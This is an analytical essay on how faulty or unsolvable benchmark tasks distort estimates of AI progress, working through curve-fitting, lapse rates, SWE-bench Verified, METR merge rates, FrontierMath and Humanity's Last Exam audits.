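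Hofmann and colleagues tested OLMo2-7B, a small open model, on HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning. During the last 30 percent of training, the model's accuracy on 500 randomly chosen questions fluctuated around the same level, but its estimated ability, based on 500 deliberately chosen questions, kept rising until the end.

Hofmann and colleagues tested how consistently different measures of performance rose during training, across six models and six benchmarks. They used a rank correlation that equals 1 if the measure never falls. With 500 questions, the average correlation was 0.79 for accuracy on random questions, 0.85 for ability estimated from random questions and 0.88 for ability estimated from chosen questions. More than half of the gain therefore came from estimating ability, which gives more weight to questions that separate strong models from weak ones, and the rest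 came from choosing the questions.

Mislabelled questions often distinguish poorly between stronger and weaker models, so the procedure rarely selects them. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while a set chosen by the procedure contained 0.01.

A flat score therefore doesn't prove that a model has stopped improving, even on the skill that the benchmark tests. But OLMo2-7B was not one of the most capable models of its time. The other 102 models' answers had already shown which of the harder questions were solvable and how hard they were. OLMo2-7B had not yet learned to answer some of these questions, so its progress could show up in its answers to them.

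For a model stronger than all the others, there may be no such questions left. Hofmann and colleagues point out that their procedure would quickly start giving it the questions that no other model has solved. These all have the same estimated difficulty, so the procedure can't distinguish between them. They recommend refitting the statistical model regularly with results from newer systems.

Refitting would help only if some of the remaining questions are solvable, because newer models would then start to pass them. Their statistical model has no upper limit, so it treats unsolvable questions as extremely hard, and a leading AI model that fails them looks as if it has reached the limit of its ability. On a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, the estimated ability of the best models could then level off for the same reason as their scores.

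## Fitting a curve with an unknown ceiling

p.b. tried to find the ceiling by fitting S-shaped curves to the scores over time, without looking at any tasks. That requires an assumption about how fast models improve, and the pace of improvement is the very thing in dispute.

### Why scores might follow an S-curve

Suppose a benchmark's tasks differ only in length, meaning the time a skilled person needs to do them, and a model passes every task shorter than its time horizon and fails the rest. Its score is then the share of tasks shorter than that horizon. As models improve, the score rises slowly while they can do only the few shortest tasks, quickly as they master tasks of middling length, and slowly again when only the longest tasks remain.

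p.b. made two assumptions that give this curve an exact shape. One is that the logarithm of the time horizon grows at a steady rate, so that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The other is that task lengths are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The score at date t is then

score(t) = C × Φ( (ln h(t) − μ) / σ )

where C is the ceiling, h(t) is the time horizon, μ and σ are the mean and the spread of the logarithms of the task lengths, and Φ is the Gaussian cumulative curve. Since ln h(t) rises in a straight line, the score follows the same S-shape over time. Multiplying by C assumes that faulty tasks are equally common at every length.

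The evidence for steady growth in the horizon is decent. Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 166 to 240 days. But o3, one of the newest models in their data, was above the trend, and they think growth may have been faster since 2024. If a benchmark's scores were rising while growth sped up, the upper half of its curve would be steeper than the formula predicts.

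#### Whether the task lengths are lognormal

The annotators' time estimates for SWE-bench Verified allow a rough check of the other assumption. The annotators estimated that 39 percent of the tasks would take under 15 minutes, 52 percent between 15 minutes and an hour, and 8 percent between one and four hours. They expected only three tasks to take more than four hours.

On a bell curve, 39.2 percent of cases are below a point 0.274 standard deviations under the mean, and 91 percent are below a point 1.341 standard deviations above it. If those points correspond to 15 and 60 minutes, then

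σ = ln(60 / 15) / (1.341 + 0.274) = 0.86

μ = ln 15 + 0.274 × 0.86 = 2.94

and the median task takes e^2.94, or about 19 minutes.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can always match two cut-offs exactly, so only the four-hour cut-off tests the assumption. The lognormal curve predicts 0.8 tasks above four hours, and the benchmark has three. A log-logistic curve, which has slightly fatter tails, predicts 3.1. Three tasks are too few to choose between the two curves. OpenAI also kept as many of the long tasks as it could, so their number partly reflects that choice.

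The estimates may be wrong. Brand and Denain cite a small check by METR in which engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes to fix four of the tasks rated under 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues also found that the annotators underestimated the easiest tasks the most, compared with the times METR's contractors needed. If so, the true lengths are closer together than the estimates suggest, and models need less growth in their horizon to get through the benchmark. This may be why horizons calculated from the annotators' times doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

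Models' success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, so the exact distribution of task lengths matters less than it would if models switched from passing to failing at one length. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time is one-sixth to one-quarter of the length at which it succeeds half the time. By rough arithmetic, a decline that gradual would make SWE-bench Verified's S-curve two to three times as wide as the spread of task lengths alone would.

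### p.b.'s test for a slowdown

p.b. proposed to use this reasoning as a test of whether AI progress is slowing. One fits the Gaussian curve to the first part of a benchmark's climb and checks whether the rest of the climb keeps to it. Steady improvement gives a symmetric curve. If the ceiling is 100 percent, for example, the rise from 50 to 80 percent should take as long as the rise from 20 to 50. A slowdown stretches the upper half, which p.b. called a fatter right tail. p.b. expected the signal from any one benchmark to be weak and suggested combining several.

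Faulty tasks also stretch the upper half of the curve. Suppose models improve steadily on a benchmark with a ceiling of 83.6 percent, the figure that OpenAI's audit implies for SWE-bench Verified. If the best score takes six months to rise from 20 to 50 percent, it will take about 9.2 months to rise from 50 to 80. Someone who assumed a ceiling of 100 percent would conclude that progress had slowed by about a third.

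A group of unusually hard tasks has a similar effect, even if they are all sound. Suppose a tenth of the tasks are harder than the rest by three standard deviations on the log-length scale. With steady improvement, the scores at equal intervals might be 45, 76, 90, 95 and 98 percent. Without the hard group, they would be 50, 84, 98 and then almost 100 percent.

Letting the fitting procedure choose the ceiling doesn't solve the problem. If progress slows, the procedure can fit the flattening scores by lowering the ceiling, and the curve will look symmetric again. p.b. suspected that this had happened in the four fits that levelled off below 80 percent.

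Combining benchmarks reduces random error, but unsolvable tasks stretch the upper half of the curve on every benchmark that has them. With ten benchmarks, the random error of the average would be about a third as large as with one, while the average distortion from unsolvable tasks would stay the same. The combined estimate could therefore show a slowdown that didn't happen, with a small margin of error. Contamination distorts the curve in the opposite direction by raising later scores, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

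### Why the scores alone cannot decide

The problem is more general than p.b.'s test. For any series of rising scores, one can choose a ceiling and then find a history of improvement that fits the scores perfectly.

This is easiest to show with log-odds. If a model scores s on a benchmark with ceiling C, define its ability as

θ = ln( s / (C − s) )

This is zero when the model's score is half the ceiling, and it has no upper limit. The logistic curve is close to the Gaussian one and easier to calculate with. On a logistic curve, steady progress means θ rises by the same amount each period.

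Suppose the best scores on a benchmark, measured every half-year, are 3.8, 14.6, 40, 65.4, 76.2 and 79.1 percent. The table shows the ability that these scores imply under two ceilings. (The gains come from unrounded scores.)

| Score (%) | Ability, ceiling 80% | Gain | Ability, ceiling 95% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | −3.0 | | −3.18 | |
| 14.6 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −1.71 | 1.47 |
| 40.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | −0.32 | 1.39 |
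| 65.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.79 | 1.11 |
| 76.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.40 | 0.61 |
| 79.1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.61 | 0.21 |

A curve can fit all six scores exactly with either ceiling, but progress continues at a constant pace if the ceiling is 80 percent and slows to a seventh of its initial pace if it is 95 percent.

The same is true of any scores and any ceiling above the highest of them. Solving the definition of θ for the score gives

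s = C / (1 + e^(−θ))

so the abilities calculated from the scores always give back the same scores. More frequent measurements wouldn't help, because each new score would come with its own θ. A score clearly above 80 percent would rule out the lower ceiling, at least if contamination or luck didn't explain it. Otherwise the choice between ceilings has to come from outside the series, either from an audit of the tasks or from an assumption about how fast models improve.

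The early scores are almost the same on either account. One extra point of score is worth

C / ( s(C − s) )

in log-odds. At a score of 15 percent, this is about 0.08 under both ceilings. At 79 percent, it is still about 0.08 if the ceiling is 95, but 1.01 if the ceiling is 80. The ceiling therefore matters most at the end of the series, which is where one would look for a slowdown.

p.b.'s conclusion that progress slowed depends entirely on an outside estimate of how many tasks are faulty. The fitted curves would look just the same if that estimate were wrong.

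### How a wrong upper limit distorts the slope

Psychologists who study perception have the same difficulty with their own S-curves. In a typical experiment, a person tries to detect a faint pattern, and the share of correct answers rises with its contrast. But people sometimes blink or press the wrong button however strong the contrast, causing errors that psychologists call lapses.

Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, use a curve that, like the four-parameter model, has a lower and an upper limit. The upper limit, which corresponds to a benchmark's ceiling, is 1 − λ, where λ is the lapse rate. Many researchers had set λ to zero.

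Wichmann and Hill show how much fixing the lapse rate, λ, at zero can distort a fit. In their example, an observer completes six blocks of up to 50 trials. After the observer answers all 49 trials correctly in the block with the strongest stimulus, the fitted slope is 1.045. On the 50th trial the observer blinks, has to guess, and guesses wrong. With λ fixed at zero, that one mistake lowers the fitted slope to 0.560. With λ free to vary, the estimated lapse rate is 1.4 percent and the slope is 1.062, almost the same as before.

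The slope changes so much because maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, heavily penalises a curve for predicting near-certain success where a failure occurred. If the curve can't level off below 100 percent, only flattening the whole curve can reduce that penalty.

The slope of a curve of benchmark scores over time is the pace of improvement. With the ceiling at 80 percent, a straight line through the log-odds of the six invented scores has a slope of 1.5 per half-year. Wrongly setting the ceiling at 100 percent lowers the slope to 0.93, which understates the pace. Setting it too low, at 79.5 percent, makes progress seem to speed up, because the last half-year's gain in log-odds becomes 2.2 instead of 1.5.

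METR's time horizons show the effect on real data. Its standard curve sets the success rate on very short tasks at close to 100 percent, but models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports an experiment that counted every attempt by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success. This could only improve the model's record, but its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper and reached 50 percent at a shorter task length. The 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

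METR also tried setting the upper limit at 99.5 percent, based loosely on how often people fail trivial tasks. This change alone would lower Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon only to about 11 hours, by rough arithmetic from METR's results. Across the reasonable curves METR tried, the 50 percent horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80 percent horizon by a factor of 2. Opus 4.6 was more sensitive to the choice of curve than most models because few tasks in the collection were long enough to challenge it.

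#### Why a free limit can also mislead

The obvious remedy is to estimate the upper limit as part of the fit, as p.b. did. Wichmann and Hill restricted this estimate, allowing only lapse rates (the gap between the upper limit and perfect performance) between 0 and 6 percent. They warn that a fit can give a misleadingly high lapse rate if the experiment included no stimuli on which the observer performs near the limit.

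Palamedes Toolbox's *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a guide to software for fitting these curves, simulates an observer who never lapses, so the true upper limit is 100 percent. The observer completes 3,000 trials at five intensities but answers only 85 percent correctly at the strongest. The best-fitting curve has a lapse rate of 6.6 percent, which puts the limit at 93.4 percent. Curves with lapse rates of zero and 10 percent fit about equally well, because all three are practically identical over the tested range and separate only beyond it.

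A fitted limit can therefore be too low by chance even if every task is sound and progress is steady. p.b.'s curves may have had this problem, depending on how close the scores were to the true ceiling. p.b. also had far less data than 3,000 trials, since a ranking of models over time has at most a few dozen useful scores.

The guide's main advice is to include some "free trials", with stimuli so strong that only a lapse could cause an error. The closest equivalent for a benchmark would be to check how often the best models fail the easiest tasks, though not all of those failures are due to faults. The study *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts only errors at the curve's limit as lapses, because people can also make errors when even the easiest stimuli are not easy enough. Some of SWE-bench Verified's 15-minute tasks took engineers more than an hour, so a model could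 fail one just because it is hard.

The guide also suggests estimating one lapse rate from several experiments together. For benchmarks, this would mean fitting one ceiling to several rankings that use the same tasks and grader. It wouldn't work across different benchmarks, since each has its own faults.

With very few scores, it may be better not to estimate the ceiling from the curve. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a post about alternatives to METR's curve, considers a more realistic model but recommends curves with only two adjustable numbers for now, because the data are probably too noisy for more. For an audited benchmark, one can take the ceiling from the audit and calculate the pace for a range of plausible ceilings.

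### The pace on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's account of SWE-bench Verified gives three scores to work with. GPT-4o scored 33.2 percent in August 2024, the best score was 74.9 percent a year later, and it was 80.9 percent six months after that. With a ceiling of 100 percent, the gain in the first year was

ln(74.9 / 25.1) − ln(33.2 / 66.8) = 1.79

The gain in the next half-year was 0.35, or 0.70 a year. With a ceiling of 83.6 percent, the first-year gain was

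ln(74.9 / 8.7) − ln(33.2 / 50.4) = 2.57

and the gain in the next half-year was 1.25, or 2.49 a year. The last column of the table uses November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9 percent, as the end date instead of February 2026.

| Ceiling | Gain per year, August 2024 to August 2025 | August 2025 to February 2026 | August to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
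| 90% | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 83.6% | 2.6 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

OpenAI's dates imply that progress slowed by 60 percent if every task is solvable and hardly at all if the ceiling is 83.6 percent. The earlier and later rates would be equal if the ceiling were about 83.4 percent. Several uncertainties are large enough to change this estimate, so its close match with the audit is weak evidence that progress was steady.

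Changing the number of unsolvable tasks by 20 out of 500 is enough to turn the estimated slowdown into a speed-up. If there were ten fewer than OpenAI's audit implies, the later pace would fall to 1.8 a year, compared with 2.4 in the first year. If there were ten more, it would rise to 4.7, compared with 2.8 in the first year.

Noise in the scores matters just as much this close to the ceiling. A one-point change in the last score, up or down, moves the later pace to 1.8 or 3.4 a year if the ceiling is 83.6 percent, but only to 0.6 or 0.8 if it is 100.

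For a fuller estimate, suppose a single run's score has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, as Devstral-2's did, and that averaging five trials reduced this to 0.5 points for Opus 4.5. If the ceiling is exactly 83.6 percent, the 95 percent interval for the difference between the two yearly rates extends about 1.1 on either side of the estimate. The later pace could have been anywhere from just over half the earlier one to about 40 percent faster.

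The choice of end date has an even larger effect. A record stands until another model beats it, so the measured pace is fastest just after a new record and falls every day until the next one. OpenAI's six months include about three in which nobody improved on Opus 4.5. If the period ends in November instead, even a ceiling of 90 percent gives no slowdown, and a ceiling of 83.6 gives a pace twice as fast as before. Neither date is clearly right, because ending on the day of a record overstates the pace, while ending three months later may only reflect the gap between two releases.

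The first score is also open to question, because GPT-4o's 33.2 percent came from the best of several harnesses. Brand and Denain note that GPT-4o scored only 23 percent with another harness, SWE-Agent. Starting from 23 percent makes later progress look slower, because it raises the first year's gain from 1.8 to 2.3 with a ceiling of 100 percent, and from 2.6 to 3.1 with a ceiling of 83.6 percent.

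The slowdown is fairly clear assuming every task is solvable, since the pace falls whichever end date one chooses. At the ceiling the audit implies, one can't tell from three scores whether the pace rose or fell.

### The dispute over METR's merge rates

One way around the problem is to use a measure on which models are still far from the ceiling. In METR's study, project maintainers accepted 68 percent of the human patches and, by a rough calculation from the study's averages, only a little over a fifth of the models' patches. At that level, the exact ceiling has little effect on the estimated pace of progress. But METR tested only five models.

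The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* argues that these merge rates show no improvement since early 2025. The blogger compared three descriptions of the five rates: a gently rising line, like METR's; a step, with a jump near the end of 2024 and no change after it; and a constant, meaning no improvement over the whole period.

The comparison used leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the line or constant to four of the five models and predicts the merge rate of the fifth. It does this with each model left out in turn, then averages the squared errors. A lower average means better predictions.

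| Description | Average squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | 0.0129 | 11.4 points |
| Step | 0.0117 | 10.8 points |
| Constant | 0.0100 | 10.0 points |

The constant predicted best, and Entropic Thoughts concludes that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. But the line's typical error, which is the square root of its score, was only 1.4 points larger than the constant's.

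With so few models, this test favours a constant even when there is real improvement. A line has a slope to estimate as well as a level, and the release dates make the slope harder to estimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in mid-2024, about eight months before the next model, while the other four came out within about seven months of one another in 2025. When the test leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it fits a line to the four later models and extends it backwards over a gap longer than the period they cover, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the prediction.

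By rough arithmetic, a line fitted to models with these release dates predicts better on average than a constant only if the true rise over the whole period is more than about 2.4 times the random error in a single merge rate. With 95 tasks and an acceptance rate of about a fifth, sampling alone gives an error of about 4 points, so a constant would predict better on average if the true rise over those 15 months were less than about 10 points. Differences between models that are unrelated to release date raise that threshold. For example, METR found that GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, which would pull its merge rate below the line.

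We can't learn much about the step from the test either. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet came before the jump, so when the test leaves it out, no data remain for estimating the lower level. The blogger also chose the step after looking at the plot, which gives the step an advantage that cross-validation doesn't remove.

A constant can predict well even when the estimated improvement isn't zero. METR found that the maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the automatic ones, by 15.5 points a year before dividing by the human baseline and 9.6 after. Those figures imply that the raw merge rate rose by about 12 or 13 points a year on its fitted line. If sampling is the only source of error, the standard error of that slope is about 4 points a year, so the rise over the full period is probably real.

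The data since early 2025 are too few to show whether improvement continued or stopped. The slope fitted to four models over about seven months has a standard error of about 9 points a year. Even if the merge rate had kept rising by 12 points a year, it would be expected to gain only about 7 points in that time, and a flat stretch like the one in the plot would not be surprising.

Splitting the results by project shows how unstable such trends are. The automatic scores rose 21 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores on Sphinx and 24 points faster on pytest, but 12 points slower on scikit-learn. The standard errors were between 8 and 11 points.

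A merge rate can also stay flat while patches get better, because it counts only acceptances. METR found that maintainers accepted a similar share of patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. But many more of Opus 4's patches passed the automatic tests, and maintainers then rejected them only for code quality, such as not following the project's style standards. The blog post notes that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and leaves open whether those models are better.

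## Correcting the tasks and scoring the models again

Scores alone can't show whether a plateau comes from unsolvable tasks or slowing progress, so the most direct test is to repair the faulty tasks and run the same models again. If the grader and harness also stay the same, any gain beyond the usual noise comes from the repairs.

Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 tasks, and reviewers decide that 12 of the 20 it failed are faulty. Excluding those 12, it passes 80 of 88, or 91 percent. If the faults caused the 12 failures, the model should pass the repaired tasks at about the same rate, or about 11 of the 12, which would raise its score on all 100 tasks to 91 percent. If the repaired tasks are too hard for it, it will fail most of them again and its score will stay near 80 percent.

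A higher score shows that the old ceiling was too low, but finding out whether progress slowed requires rerunning several generations of models. The four models in the opening example scored 60, 72, 77 and 79 percent. If 20 answers in the key were wrong, and the models do as well on those questions as on the others after the correction, their new scores will be 75, 90, 96 and 99 percent. Each model then makes less than half as many mistakes as the one before. If the key was right, the scores stay the same and the slowdown remains.

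### Why removing tasks is weaker evidence

Auditors often remove faulty tasks instead of repairing them, because removal takes less work. But removing tasks that a model failed always raises its score. In the example, the model gets 80 out of 88, or 91 percent, even if the reviewers were wrong and all 12 tasks were sound. If the tasks are repaired, the model could score anywhere from 80 to 92 percent, so the result can show that the reviewers were wrong.

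In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) used both methods. They had physicists check questions from six physics benchmarks, then scored the models again on the corrected sets. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on five of the benchmarks, averaged over four attempts. The fourth column is calculated as if the model had failed every question the physicists removed and nothing else had changed.

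| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Original score | Highest score from removal alone | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 30.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 17.6% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 100% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 82.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 62.2% | 87.2% |

CMT-Benchmark, a set of questions on the theory of solids and liquids, gives the clearest result. The physicists checked all 50 questions, whether or not the model had answered them correctly. They repaired 29, removed one, and kept the same grader. Removing one question could explain about one point of the 26-point gain, so nearly all of the gain came from the repairs. Some of the faulty questions were solvable even before the repairs. GPT-5.6-Sol originally scored 61 percent, so even if it passed all 20 sound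 questions, it must have passed about a third of the 30 faulty ones.

On HLE-Physics, the physics part of the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark, removing questions could by itself explain the whole gain. The physicists read only the 98 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate set of runs, and judged 86 of them faulty. The higher score is not further evidence that those questions were faulty. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose failures played no part in choosing the questions, passed 65 percent of the remaining questions and roughly 9 percent of the removed ones. Such a gap would be expected if the removed questions were faulty, but also if they were just very hard.

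The gains on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics came mostly from a new grader. In one PHYBench problem, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the answer key had √6P/18. These are equal, but the original grader gave the model no credit.

The new grading also mattered on the sixth benchmark, CritPt, where GPT-5.6-Sol's reported score was 32.3 percent on 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues didn't have the official answers, so the physicists worked out their own for 56 of the problems. The model scored 82.6 percent on these before any rewording, and 87.5 percent on the 54 that remained after the repairs. Comparing only the 32.3 and 87.5 percent scores would therefore greatly overstate the effect of the rewording.

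### Safeguards against a biased correction

The standard reviewers agree on in advance must cover missing information, since almost any question omits something. Ansari and colleagues counted a missing assumption as a fault only if the answer depends on it and a reader cannot infer it from the question. One CritPt problem asked for the energy of a magnetic system without saying which of two standard conventions to use. The conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, so the problem had no single correct answer. The physicists fixed it by writing out the formula.

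A repair can also make a problem easier, for example by revealing the method. The model's score would then rise even if the original problem had been sound. Writing out the formula in the CritPt problem makes clear which convention to use, but the model still has to do the calculation. For every repair, a second expert could compare the two versions to check that the new one isn't easier in this way.

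Reviewers should also judge the tasks without knowing which ones the models failed. The physicists in Ansari and colleagues' study had to look at the models' answers to find grading errors. But a well-written wrong answer can persuade a reviewer that the key is wrong. To avoid this, one person could check the question and its key, and another could then compare the model's answer with the key.

Checking passed tasks as well shows whether the reviewers are too harsh. In the 100-task example, they called 12 of the 20 failed tasks faulty, or 60 percent. If they also call 60 percent of the 80 passed tasks faulty, their verdicts do not explain why the model failed some tasks and passed others. Removing every task they called faulty would leave 32 passes out of 40, so the model's score would still be 80 percent.

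Even a careful correction can leave many faults in a benchmark. *SALUS* (2026) reports faults in 68 of 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. When BIRD's maintainers updated the benchmark in November 2025, after their own manual review, they changed 21 of those 68 tasks. They left the other 47 unchanged, so at least 23.5 percent of the sample was still faulty. If a model scored 76 percent on the updated version, readers might blame the model for failures that the remaining faults had caused.

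### FrontierMath before and after its correction

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, which runs it, divides the problems into Tiers 1 to 3 and a harder Tier 4. Models submit a short program that returns the answer.

Epoch AI originally estimated that 7 percent of FrontierMath problems had errors. In October 2025, its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2 percent of them and used 10 percent as a cautious estimate of the error rate. At that rate, the highest achievable score would have been about 90 percent.

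According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI fixed an error in the statement of a public problem in January 2026. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written, but the grader had rejected their answers. Epoch AI also corrected the statement of another problem in Tier 4, but reran it only for models that had scored above 10 percent on that tier. This could slightly exaggerate the best models' lead, because weaker models had no chance to gain from the correction.

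Epoch AI later reported, in a notice dated 11 May 2026 on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, that a much larger, AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of these flags were valid and planned a thorough human review before publishing new scores. It released the corrected version on 12 June and lists the changes on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page.

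| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Problems left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Epoch AI had corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42 percent), even though expert mathematicians had written and checked them. It called the errors "small but critical" in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If every error made its problem impossible to pass, the highest possible score before the corrections was 57 percent on Tiers 1 to 3 and 62 percent on Tier 4. If only a third of the problems had fatal errors, as the first flags suggested, it was about 67 percent. Both estimates are far below the 90 percent that Epoch AI's earlier figure implied.

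#### The same models on both versions

According to Epoch AI, all scores were higher on the corrected version, while the models' ranking was similar. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by a consulting firm, gives Tier 4 scores on both versions for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and for AI co-mathematician, a Google system. The post took some of these scores from a secondary leaderboard, and the settings may have differed between runs.

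Epoch AI keeps two Tier 4 problems public and tests models on the rest, so there were 48 scored problems before the correction and 41 after it. GPT-5.5 originally scored 35.4 percent, or 17 of 48. Even if it had failed all seven removed problems, removing them would only have raised its score to 17 of 41, or 41 percent. It scored 72.5 percent on the new version, so most of the gain must have come from something else, most likely the correction of 12 other problems.

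The example at the start of this section suggests another check. If faults caused the failures, repairing the faulty problems should give about the same score as dropping them all. The third column of the table gives the score with them dropped, assuming that all 19 faulty problems were among the 48 and that neither system had passed any of the 19.

| System | Original version | Original version without the 19 faulty problems | Corrected version |
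|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 59% | 72.5% |
| AI co-mathematician | 48% | 79% | 75.6% |

The Google system's two scores agree well. GPT-5.5 did better on the corrected version than expected, but with so few problems the difference is only a little over one standard error. The results fit the view that faults in the tasks lowered both systems' scores, but they are weak evidence for it because they cover only two systems and AI co-mathematician's original run had no limit on computing power.

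#### Problems that no model had solved

The correction also changes how to read Epoch AI's earlier study of problems that no model had solved. By October 2025, models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, or 57 percent, at least once. Epoch AI estimated that this share would level off below 70 percent even with unlimited reruns of the same models. After setting aside 10 percent for errors, it concluded that about 20 percent of the problems were probably too hard for those models.

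If a third of the 290 problems had fatal errors and no model had passed any of these, they would make up about 97 of the 125 unsolved problems, leaving only about 28 sound problems, or 10 percent of the set, unsolved. To look for problems that GPT-5 might solve with more attempts, Epoch AI had also run it 100 more times on ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none. On the same assumptions, seven or eight of those ten would have had fatal errors, so more attempts would not have helped with them.

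Epoch AI had projected that the best score on the original version of FrontierMath would reach 70 percent in the first half of 2026. That was probably impossible because that version had a ceiling between 57 and 67 percent, and the missed forecast would have looked like a slowdown in AI progress. On the corrected Tiers 1 to 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87 percent in June.

#### What a score of 97.6 percent shows about the old ceiling

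In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the corrected Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 scored problems. The new version's ceiling is therefore at least close to 100 percent, and AI can solve almost all of the problems Epoch AI corrected.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page notes, so Astra may have had an advantage. But Claude Fable 5, from a different company, scored 88 percent (36 of 41).

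On the original Tier 4, a model as good as Astra would probably have scored only about 61 percent if it could pass none of the 19 faulty problems. Scores would have levelled off there even as models kept improving. GPT-5.5 scored 35.4 percent, well below that level, but the faults may still have roughly halved its score.

### Older benchmarks with cleaner labels

On older benchmarks, scores usually level off at 90 or 95 percent, and researchers tend to blame the remaining errors on faulty questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tested that assumption on 15 benchmarks. They gave questions from each to several leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong labels where they could and removed badly written questions. Their aim was to make a perfect score possible on the cleaned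 versions, which they call "platinum" benchmarks. They then counted the mistakes 24 models made on them.

The table gives the results for six of the benchmarks. The last column shows the remaining mistakes of OpenAI's o1, the most reliable model in the study, at its high effort setting.

| Benchmark | Questions | Removed | Relabelled | Share of models' errors due to the benchmark | Mistakes by o1 after cleaning |
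|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple maths) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% | 0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% | 2 |
| MMLU high school maths | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5% | 1 |
| TabFact (reading tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 | 75% | 0 |
| DROP (reading) | 250 | 41 | 6 | 77% | 0 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 10% | 5 |

On 8 of the 14 text benchmarks, most of the recorded errors came from the benchmark rather than the models. On SVAMP, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3. But faulty questions explained only part of the shortfall. On GSM8K, the average fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the errors were real. All 24 models still made some mistakes. By rough arithmetic, o1 failed 13 of the 2,752 cleaned text questions, or 0.5 percent.

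Removing questions that models failed was bound to reduce errors here too. But Vendrow and colleagues don't seem to have been too quick to reject hard questions, since they removed only two from MMLU, where models made many mistakes. Their corrections also matched a separate team's on 99 of the 100 MMLU questions that both had checked, and they think the other team got the remaining one wrong. The number of faults they found is a lower bound, because they didn't read questions where every model's answer matched the key.

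Clean labels also make it easier to see how models fail. Vendrow and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up a number that was already whole. In one question, 67 classrooms of 66 students each were going on a trip in six-seat buses. The model correctly calculated that they needed 737 buses, then answered 738. When the researchers wrote similar questions whose answer was a prime number, the model made this mistake 20 percent of the time.

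Real mistakes also remain in the newer physics results. Physicists attributed only 19 of the 308 recorded errors to the model, and the rest to the questions, answer keys or graders. But on the corrected sets, GPT-5.6-Sol still gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts on 45 questions. One of these required the model to find three numbers (48, 16 and 128) and add them. It found all three every time, but then added their reciprocals.

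### The ceiling of Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced 2,500 expert-written questions across dozens of subjects. By September 2026, the best score on its text-only questions was 61.4 percent. No one has yet published a fully corrected version that establishes the highest achievable score, but that score can be estimated from several audits.

The way the organisers chose the questions probably raised the share of faulty ones. Ríos (2025) explains in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that they designed the benchmark so that the leading models of the time would fail it. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer key, and models fail all 50 but only a fifth of the 950 sound questions. A filter that keeps only failed questions would keep 50 faulty and 190 sound ones, raising the share of faulty questions from 5 to 21 percent.

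Reviewers were unlikely to catch all of these. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. It used one of its own AI agents and independent experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30 percent of the official answers and supported about 50 percent. The other 20 percent depended on interpretation.

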